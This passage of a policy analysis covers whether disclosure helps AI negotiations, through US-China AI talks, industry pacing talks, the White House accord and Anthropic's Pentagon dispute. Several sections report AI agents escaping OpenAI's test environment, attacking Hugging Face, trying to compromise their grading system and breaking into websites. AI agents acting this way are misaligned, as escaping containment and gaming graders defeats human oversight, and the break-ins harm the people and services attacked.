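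The Shaikh Group, a private organisation that mediates mainly in the Middle East, convened the meetings. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so only the Western side included companies that would have to follow any safety standards the group proposed. Participants said their ideas had contributed to discussions around a UN Security Council meeting on AI in July and Britain's AI summit in November. Their influence on the Security Council meeting is hard to judge because it took place in the same month as the group's first session.

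The newspaper story does not look like an attempt to put pressure on anyone. Several participants spoke anonymously, but the Shaikh Group's chief executive explained its aims on the record, and the Chinese embassy in London gave a friendly statement. The story contained no offers or quarrels. The talks were not deadlocked, since the participants were already planning more meetings.

Another Track II group, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, deliberately publishes its conclusions. In its 2023 statement, Chinese and Western scientists warned that advanced AI would endanger humanity's existence in the coming decades. The signatories included Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists. They asked developers to spend more on safety and called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and procedures for shutting a system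 down instantly. In Beijing in March 2024, the group added a list of red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

Publishing its statements suits this group because it wants to show that Chinese and Western scientists can agree. It is less clear whether the statements influenced the two governments, which have not jointly adopted any of these proposals. American and Chinese leaders have since often talked about keeping AI under human control, but many other people have too, so the statements may not be the reason.

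### Why the official talks stalled

President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Press reports had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, but the leaders announced only that their governments would talk about AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

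Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper two years later that the large American delegation had arrived with high hopes but quickly lost them. They said the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls on chips. Some of this was already apparent from the readouts, in which the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China said it had objected firmly to American restrictions.

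Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two reasons for the failure. He thought Chinese officials naturally distrusted any American proposal to limit a capability and saw it as "being a trap". He also thought they did not expect AI to match human abilities across the board as soon as many Americans did, so losing control of it seemed a remote problem to them.

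Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva meeting, doubts that China was ever so uninterested. He points out that leading Chinese developers complain openly that they have too little compute to keep up. If Remler is right, Chinese delegates may have played down the danger because they did not want limits that would keep their country in second place. A Chinese delegate might instead say that the Americans refused to discuss the one policy that was harming China.

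On any of these accounts, disclosure would have achieved little. Each government had already published its main complaint. A transcript might have embarrassed the Chinese delegates, but it would not have made them trust the United States or persuaded Washington to sell China better chips.

### The nuclear accord of November 2024

Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI. At their meeting in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal", and both governments included it in their official summaries of the meeting.

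Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in Track II talks on military AI, told KPBS that the accord "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" among unofficial experts. His claim is plausible, since Sarah Beran says Track II talks also helped prepare for the resumption of military talks in 2023.

But Shanahan was describing the value of his own work, and "only possible" is a strong claim. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar public commitments, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China agreed six months later, so public pressure could explain the accord equally well. The accord was also easy to accept, because it required no inspections and neither government had to give up weapons or chips. Without Chinese records, it isn't possible to say how much the unofficial talks, the public appeal and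 Biden's last meeting with Xi each contributed.

The accord did not lead to more talks. Sullivan says he advised Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem interested. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 without setting up any talks on AI.

### Quiet discussions before the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel. The discussions took place before Trump's state visit to Beijing in mid-May. A few days before the visit, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a communication channel on AI but had not decided how formal it should be.

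Such a briefing, by an unnamed official to a group of reporters, was almost certainly authorised, so it was a disclosure rather than a leak. The official was also cautious, announcing an aim but leaving the details open, so Trump and Xi could have settled for something vaguer without having to back down. The intended audience may have been in Washington. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the newspaper that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Many thought that whichever country won the race to advanced AI would win everything. The briefing gave these sceptics some warning.

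Four days after the visit ended, China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, Chow wrote in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that the governments had announced few details.

### A proposal described in public

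On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent said publicly that they had discussed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He also called for more transparency between the two leading AI powers, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was much shorter, with only one sentence on AI, which reported that the two teams had discussed it but gave no details.

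Five days later the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Bessent's disclosure is more likely to have worked than any other in these talks. He described an American idea without revealing anything China had offered, made no threat, and left China free to accept.

As far as the public record shows, China had not been refusing the channel, and Bessent was describing a proposal that was already going well. Xi had seemed to favour an emergency channel in 2023, and in May 2026 he had agreed to a dialogue on AI. Both governments also needed something to announce at the end of a state visit. If Chinese officials had rejected the channel in August and accepted it a few days after Bessent spoke, publicity would be a reasonable explanation for the change.

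### Two readouts in September

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and China published its own account the next day. The table compares the wording quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026) with that in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
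| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" an SI dialogue on risks and benefits | The two countries agreed to establish an AI dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents |
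| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The two governments evidently had a common text, or something close to one, which makes their disagreement over what to call the technology more noticeable. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry continued to write "AI".

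The ministry tactfully handled a claim about what a leader had said in private. It did not contradict Trump, and Xi did not have to adopt an American slogan. The US and Chinese governments were using different names for the same technology, whereas the rival summaries of the 2015 Iran framework differed on substance.

The difference could still cause trouble later. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which is narrower than what Trump means by it. If an ordinary Chinese AI system shut down an American hospital's computers by mistake, an official who didn't want to report the incident could argue that no superintelligence was involved. An agreed definition of "incident" would remove the problem.

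Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the text would cover a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. These decisions would make the channel useful, but the governments had either not made them or not published them.

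The leaders' public remarks differed more than their governments' texts did. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On 28 September, China's foreign ministry praised the dialogue and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. On 2 October, The Star ran the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), just as Trump announced a voluntary accord among American companies.

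Trump's comments do not seem to have undone the agreement, since Bessent kept preparing for the next round. Trump may have been reassuring Americans who feared that talks with China would slow their own companies. If so, Chinese officials probably understood this and paid more attention to the text than to his remarks.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had announced much of the American agenda in advance. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Three days before the meeting, the United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

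China published a readout the same day. The United States had not yet published one when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared on 20 November. The American account of what the leaders had agreed on AI came mostly from television interviews. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump spoke to NBC on the day of the meeting. Bessent spoke to CNBC the next day. The table shows their remarks alongside the Chinese readout in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

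| Subject | Trump and Bessent | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" but did not define them | Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks |
| Human control | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi said AI should always remain under human control |
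| Military use | AI should not take major military action on its own | Nothing |
| Incident channel and dialogue | Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance them | Nothing |
| Regulation | Trump opposed strong rules that would hold the technology back | Nothing |

These accounts don't contradict each other, but they differ much more than the September texts do. The Chinese sentence on AI describes what Xi called for, not what the two leaders agreed to. "Human control" in that sentence could include control of weapons, or it could mean only that AI should stay under the control of the people who run it.

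The military understanding is the most important item and the least well documented. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. Bessent's own words also leave its scope unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the interview, in which he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles would break the first rule but not the second.

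The nuclear accord of 2024 was equally brief, but both governments published it. If China now builds a weapon that chooses its own targets, Washington can cite only a television interview with an American official. Kang Sok-ju's disputed reply to the Americans in 2002 and the unwritten Iranian commitments of June 2026 raised the same difficulty. Bessent may have hoped that describing the understanding publicly would help bind China to it. China could easily have denied his account if it was wrong, so its apparent silence is weak evidence that he was right.

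Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its opponents. He argued that unless the two countries define which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure may approve whatever the machine recommends, leaving them without real control. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

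### Shared interest or a trap

The simplest argument for the talks is that an accident could look like an attack. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar break-in was not deliberate. A channel between the two governments would help both, whichever was ahead in AI. Neither country would gain from uncontrollable agents or from the spread of cyber and biological weapons to people outside any government. Bessent has also said that later talks could cover both problems, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

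Track II participants report growing agreement about such dangers. Samm Sacks, who joined several unofficial discussions in China in the summer of 2026, told KPBS she heard a sense of "shared vulnerability". Shanahan had noticed Chinese participants admitting that their country was behind in some areas while insisting that the talks were too important to miss. However, people who attend such meetings probably favour cooperation more than their governments do. The two governments also worry about different things. American officials have concentrated on cyberattacks and loss of control, while Chinese officials have concentrated on the stability of their political system and on making their own hardware.

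Some American arguments for dialogue would worry China. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, said at a public event in July that talks help the United States see where China is going with AI and understand its vulnerabilities. Chow quotes her as asking how Americans could otherwise learn to exploit them. This argument may have been a good way to persuade sceptics in Washington, but a Chinese official who read it would find support for the view that American diplomacy is a trap. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem with arms inspections, which can expose a country's vulnerabilities to its rival.

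Americans also have a version of the trap argument. According to the Los Angeles Times, China habitually says it is behind to win concessions. Washington came to believe that it had accepted bad terms when China joined the World Trade Organization, and again in cybersecurity talks under President Barack Obama. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says some Americans also suspect that China's stated preference for practical applications of AI hides a programme to build something more powerful.

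These suspicions matter more for a treaty than for an emergency channel. A government loses little by taking a call from a rival it distrusts, but a cap on compute would require each country to build less than it could and to believe that the other was doing the same. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

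The leaders' statements support Chan. The day after returning from Shenzhen, Trump said that the two countries could create safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same article, the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. China has little reason to accept a cap on those terms. But attitudes in Washington changed within weeks of the Mythos announcement, so predictions about AI politics may not hold for long.

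### What moved the talks

In 2024 the talks deadlocked over the agenda. The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and the Chinese wanted to discuss chips. By November 2026 neither side had given way. The United States had tightened its export controls again, and China's commerce ministry said this violated an understanding between the two presidents. The two governments had still agreed on an incident channel, because it required neither of them to make concessions on chips.

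New AI capabilities explain the timing better than any disclosure does. American officials said Mythos was the reason for the quiet talks in May. Sullivan said then that the Trump team, which had ignored his advice for more than a year, had changed its attitude "in the past few weeks". The evidence about China's motives is weaker, though Remler reports that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

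Leaders' meetings probably mattered too. Every agreement between the two governments came from a meeting of their presidents, while the officials' meeting in Geneva produced none. This is partly because officials often save their results for a leader to announce. Such meetings weren't enough on their own, since Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025 without agreeing to AI talks. The obvious difference by May 2026 was Mythos, but relations had also improved, and Chan thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead made it easier for him to approve the talks.

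Publicity could still have played a smaller role. Before the meetings in September and November, Bessent said publicly what the United States wanted, which let American sceptics know what to expect and may have made it awkward for either leader to come away with nothing. In the available accounts, neither government published the other's confidential offer on AI, so these talks do not show whether doing so would work.

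The next chance for an announcement is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said in an interview reported on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade may take up much of their time, because the two governments still have to settle tariff cuts and decide what to do about a truce that expires in January. China seems to want a calm meeting. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export controls on several minerals that chipmakers need, despite the new American restrictions. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* interprets this as waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the restrictions.

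## Talks among AI companies and with the US government

Companies could slow AI development without waiting for the US and Chinese governments, but each worries about falling behind rivals that don't slow down. In the summer of 2026, three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, began private talks about safety. By the end of September, the talks were public, Anthropic's chief executive had called for an industry-wide slowdown, and executives of six companies had signed an accord with President Trump.

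### A summer of private talks

In July about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading their work. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

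The same month, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for AI. He modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson later told CNBC the companies had been talking since then, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

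Many of the companies' employees wanted a slowdown. In late July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were asking Washington to help plan one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed the request, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). By 6 September, Sloan (2026) had quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in *Pacing consensus* as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

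News of the talks came out piecemeal. According to Business Today, The Information reported that the companies were working on an industry standards body. On 11 September Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff at a meeting that the company might slow its most advanced work. He reportedly also said that OpenAI could coordinate a pause with other companies, but that it was unclear whether all would agree.

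That day Fortune asked Altman why he didn't get into a room with his rivals and make a plan. He thought that would happen, but added, "I'm not going to pre-announce private discussions," which he said the companies should share as a group. He thus confirmed that there was something to disclose without revealing what it was. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, took his answer to mean that a pact to slow development might be close.

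### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on Saturday 12 September, the day after Altman's interview. He argued for slowing down because AI was helping to build its own successors and so advancing drastically faster, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

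He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Their governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and laptops, and could publish their findings without the company editing them. A model that could escape ordinary containment would have to pass certification before its developer went further.

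The essay was more a public proposal than a disclosure of the talks, since it did not reveal what OpenAI or Google had offered in private. Industry leaders replied quickly. Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Altman's promise is a rare example of a concession made within hours of a public appeal. He had little reason to fear looking weak, because Amodei had already made the same concession and doing what Amodei asked could make a company look responsible. But Altman said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks, so he may have been ready to make the promise anyway.

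The US government was less receptive. In a post on 13 September, David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their models frightened them. He argued that they already led the field and should stop pretending they needed permission (quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). On 14 September, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax".

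China's reaction was hostile too. The state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. The proposal offered Beijing little, since Amodei wanted the United States to slow down while tightening its controls on chips for China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises him for trying to do both. It also doubts that anyone could verify the "speed limit" he proposed for AI that improves itself, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering everyday questions.

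On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed at a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He described the purpose of the talks but did not say what any company had offered.

### Why secrecy is riskier for competitors

Although two governments can lawfully agree in secret to build fewer missiles, executives whose companies secretly agree to build less may be committing a crime. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Lawfare, a court that saw a coordinated pause as a restriction on output would treat it as illegal per se, so the companies could not defend it by arguing that it made AI safer.

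Cartels seldom leave a signed contract, so courts often have to infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence. Private meetings followed by similar business decisions look suspicious, even if the participants talked only about safety. Being caught in secret talks may embarrass a government, but a company that has broken the Sherman Act can face heavy fines and lawsuits for three times the damage it caused, and its executives can go to prison.

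An unlawful agreement remains unlawful when it is made public, and competitors can also collude through public announcements. But American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for new rules. Amodei could therefore call for a law limiting AI progress much more safely than he could privately agree on a limit with Altman.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies promise each other. Lawfare describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities and stops work if the model fails. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until the problem is under control. The first developer runs little risk by stopping alone. The risk comes mainly from the others' commitment to pause too, and grows as that commitment becomes firmer.

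Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even beneficial cooperation. Amodei asked for government support, including a possible antitrust waiver, but Lehane said the three companies needed no waiver to coordinate on safety. These positions are compatible if Amodei was talking about limiting AI progress and Lehane about sharing research and test results. Holland & Knight note that existing exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection.

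Critics thought the request was self-serving. Sacks accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". Sacks was right that either company could slow down alone. But he also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and such an agreement would create the antitrust problem.

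A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. This would make safety talks less risky, but an exemption for sharing information would not obviously cover an agreement to slow down.

### The White House accord

On Tuesday 29 September, Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

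Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes four layers of control that each company must set up under the accord. Internal controls monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking into systems. A separate internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

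The table compares these terms with Amodei's proposal.

| Subject | Amodei's essay | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | Limits on the rate of progress, with certification at dangerous levels of capability | No limit |
| Outside evaluators | Permanent, employee-like access and freedom to publish | Audits of each company's controls, reported to its board |
| Common standards | Agreed among companies, with government support where the law requires it | Regular meetings to develop standards |
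| Legal force | Regulation of all leading American developers | Voluntary, though its terms might later become law |
| Antitrust | Possible waiver | No waiver |
| Other countries | Attempted coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause | No provision |

The accord kept the idea of outside checks but dropped the slowdown. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which is closer to Sacks's reply than to the essay.

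Much also depends on who the evaluators are. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much money at stake may hesitate to report bad news. Under the accord, its report goes to the board, with no stated duty to publish it.

Amodei did not treat the accord as a substitute for legislation. His second essay listed five elements that he thought any effective law should contain, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

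### What produced the accord

The accord came 17 days after the essay, so publicity may have produced it. Trump had mocked calls for guardrails on 14 September, and two weeks later he endorsed outside audits. Meta and Nvidia, which were not among the three companies in the private talks, accepted them too. But Trump conceded very little, since the accord has no legal force and does not slow anyone down. Dated drafts would help test this explanation. It would be much stronger if White House officials had begun work only after 12 September, or had added the outside auditors after Altman and Amodei promised to admit them.

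Publicity might instead have prevented a stronger private deal among the companies. Altman had reportedly talked about a coordinated pause and wanted the companies to announce their plans together. Amodei then published his own plan, which drew an attack from the president within two days. A White House ceremony about self-regulation may have replaced the pact that Fortune expected.

There is little evidence that such a deal existed, though. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* says the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow or halt development. Altman was unsure who would join a pause, and antitrust law gave all three companies a reason not to put one in writing. The talks also continued after the essay, since Lehane was still promoting them three days later. An August draft in which the companies committed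 to a pause would change this assessment, especially if one of them had withdrawn because of the essay.

The break-ins explain more of the accord than the essay does. They came before the essay, and Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for writing it. The accord's first layer includes controls to stop AI systems from hacking, which is what OpenAI's agents had done. Trump had also agreed with Xi four days earlier to create a channel for AI incidents.

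But the break-ins don't explain why the accord came in late September, when the most serious one had been public since July. The most likely explanation is that the break-ins put safety on everyone's agenda, and that the essay and the resignations made it awkward for the White House to offer nothing. The essay would deserve little credit if a draft from August already contained the four layers, and much more if officials had ignored the subject until the essay appeared.

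### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Amodei signed the accord while Anthropic, his company, was fighting the same government in court. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

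The dispute first became public on 29 January 2026, when Reuters reported it, citing anonymous sources who could have come from either side. In mid-February, unnamed officials told Axios that the Pentagon might cut Anthropic off and declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. These officials were probably using the press to pressure the company.

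Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the evening of 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. On 26 February both sides made their positions public. Amodei wrote that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that Anthropic could not in good conscience accept the terms. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

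Neither side backed down. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included protections against the same two uses. If so, Anthropic and the Pentagon may have disagreed less about what the military would do than about who had the right to decide. In private, negotiators might have found wording both sides could accept, but the public deadline left them little time, and a leader on either side who gave ground would have had to do so publicly.

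Publicity contributed to the breakdown, but so did existing policy. In January Hegseth had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts generally, so an exception for Anthropic would have been hard to grant even in private.

Going public helped Anthropic in one court. The company sued in March, filing in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures and wrote that punishing Anthropic for drawing public scrutiny to the government's contracting position was illegal retaliation. In August the California court ruled that the designation it was reviewing was unconstitutional. If Anthropic had refused the same terms privately, it would have had a weaker claim that the government was punishing it for its speech.

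In the other case, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

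## Deciding whether to disclose in talks on AI development or compute

Suppose Norland and Tavia have spent a year negotiating a cap on compute and are deadlocked. An adviser tells Norland's president that making the talks public might get Tavia to shift its position. The president could work through these questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one often makes the later ones unnecessary.

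1. What is causing the deadlock?
2. Which ratifier would publicity move, and in which direction?
3. Who is entitled to disclose the information?
4. What is the least that Norland needs to reveal?
5. How will Tavia reply?
6. Can the channel survive?
7. Would the talks leak anyway?

### Could publicity help at all?

According to the bargaining models, publicity works best if Tavia's leader would accept a deal but wrongly believes that a ratifier would refuse it. Norland can look for signs of this, such as Tavia's delegates asking how they could defend the deal at home, or Tavian legislators at Track II meetings sounding more flexible than their government says they are. If Tavia is instead refusing inspectors because they would see its military's chips, publicity would embarrass Tavia without making the inspections any safer for it.

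Norland also needs to know who would react to a disclosure. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. China therefore could not count on American public anger if it revealed that Washington had broken a private commitment.

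Disclosure might also provoke President Trump, the most important American ratifier. In Shenzhen in November 2026, he said that the United States opposed any global regulation that would restrain AI, Interfax-Ukraine reported. If China published an American draft of a compute cap, Trump would probably disown it. An American disclosure aimed at China would have to change the minds of a few senior officials, whom a private message can reach just as well. The most promising audience for publicity is probably American company executives and legislators, some of whom already want limits.

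### Whose information is it?

Under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other data from their missile tests. An annex, published as the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, set the sensible rule that only the side that supplied the data could make it public, unless the two agreed otherwise. By this rule, Norland could publish its own offer but would need Tavia's consent to publish Tavia's.

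The United States tried this kind of disclosure in May 2023, after Russia had suspended its participation in New START, the successor treaty. It voluntarily announced that it had 1,419 deployed warheads on 662 missiles and other delivery vehicles, and called on Russia to return to full compliance (The Moscow Times, 2023). Russia did not, so the announcement failed to pressure Russia into complying. But it broke no promise, and the United States can still point to it as evidence of good faith.

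In AI talks, the information often belongs to a company. If Norland reveals that a domestic company's unreleased model can hack into banks, it exposes the company as well as itself. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may stop confiding in a government safety institute that mishandles their secrets, unless the law compels them to share.

Norland should then look for the smallest disclosure that would break the deadlock. Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* calls a secret "shallow" if the public knows that the government is withholding something, and "deep" if a small group of officials conceals even that. Announcing that talks exist turns a deep secret into a shallow one. Tavian legislators can then ask their government about the talks, but the announcement doesn't reveal anyone's offer.

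If more disclosure is necessary, it should address the mistaken belief directly. Suppose Tavian legislators oppose inspections because they think Norland would never allow any in its own data centres. Norland can announce that it would, without revealing that Tavia's leader has privately offered the same.

### What would happen afterwards?

Before writing their own press release, Norland's staff could usefully draft the one Tavia might issue in response. Tavia might dispute the quotation, publish a concession that Norland made in private, or say that the offer has lapsed. If the staff can't think of a reply that lets Tavia's leader accept the deal without humiliation, the disclosure will probably only assign blame.

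Rebuilding a broken channel can take a long time. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, and that the two countries agreed to restore it only in November 2023 and made limited use of it afterwards. Their new working group on crisis communication did not meet until November 2026. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, rather than a disclosure, caused this break, so the case shows only how slow repairs can be.

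A long break would do more damage in AI than in most subjects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, it would have grown almost sixfold during the 15 months before the two countries agreed to restore their hotline. This is a good reason to keep an emergency channel for AI incidents separate from talks on compute, and to staff it with different officials, so that a dispute over a cap is less likely to interrupt both.

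Lastly, Norland should estimate how likely the talks are to leak. The risk grows with each ally, company and committee that hears about them. A newspaper story often leads to an official announcement, as it did in the base negotiations that Brown studied. Even if a leak is likely, Norland may not need to publish now, because the two governments could write a short joint statement in advance and release it only if a newspaper gets the story.

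### Does the public have a right to know?

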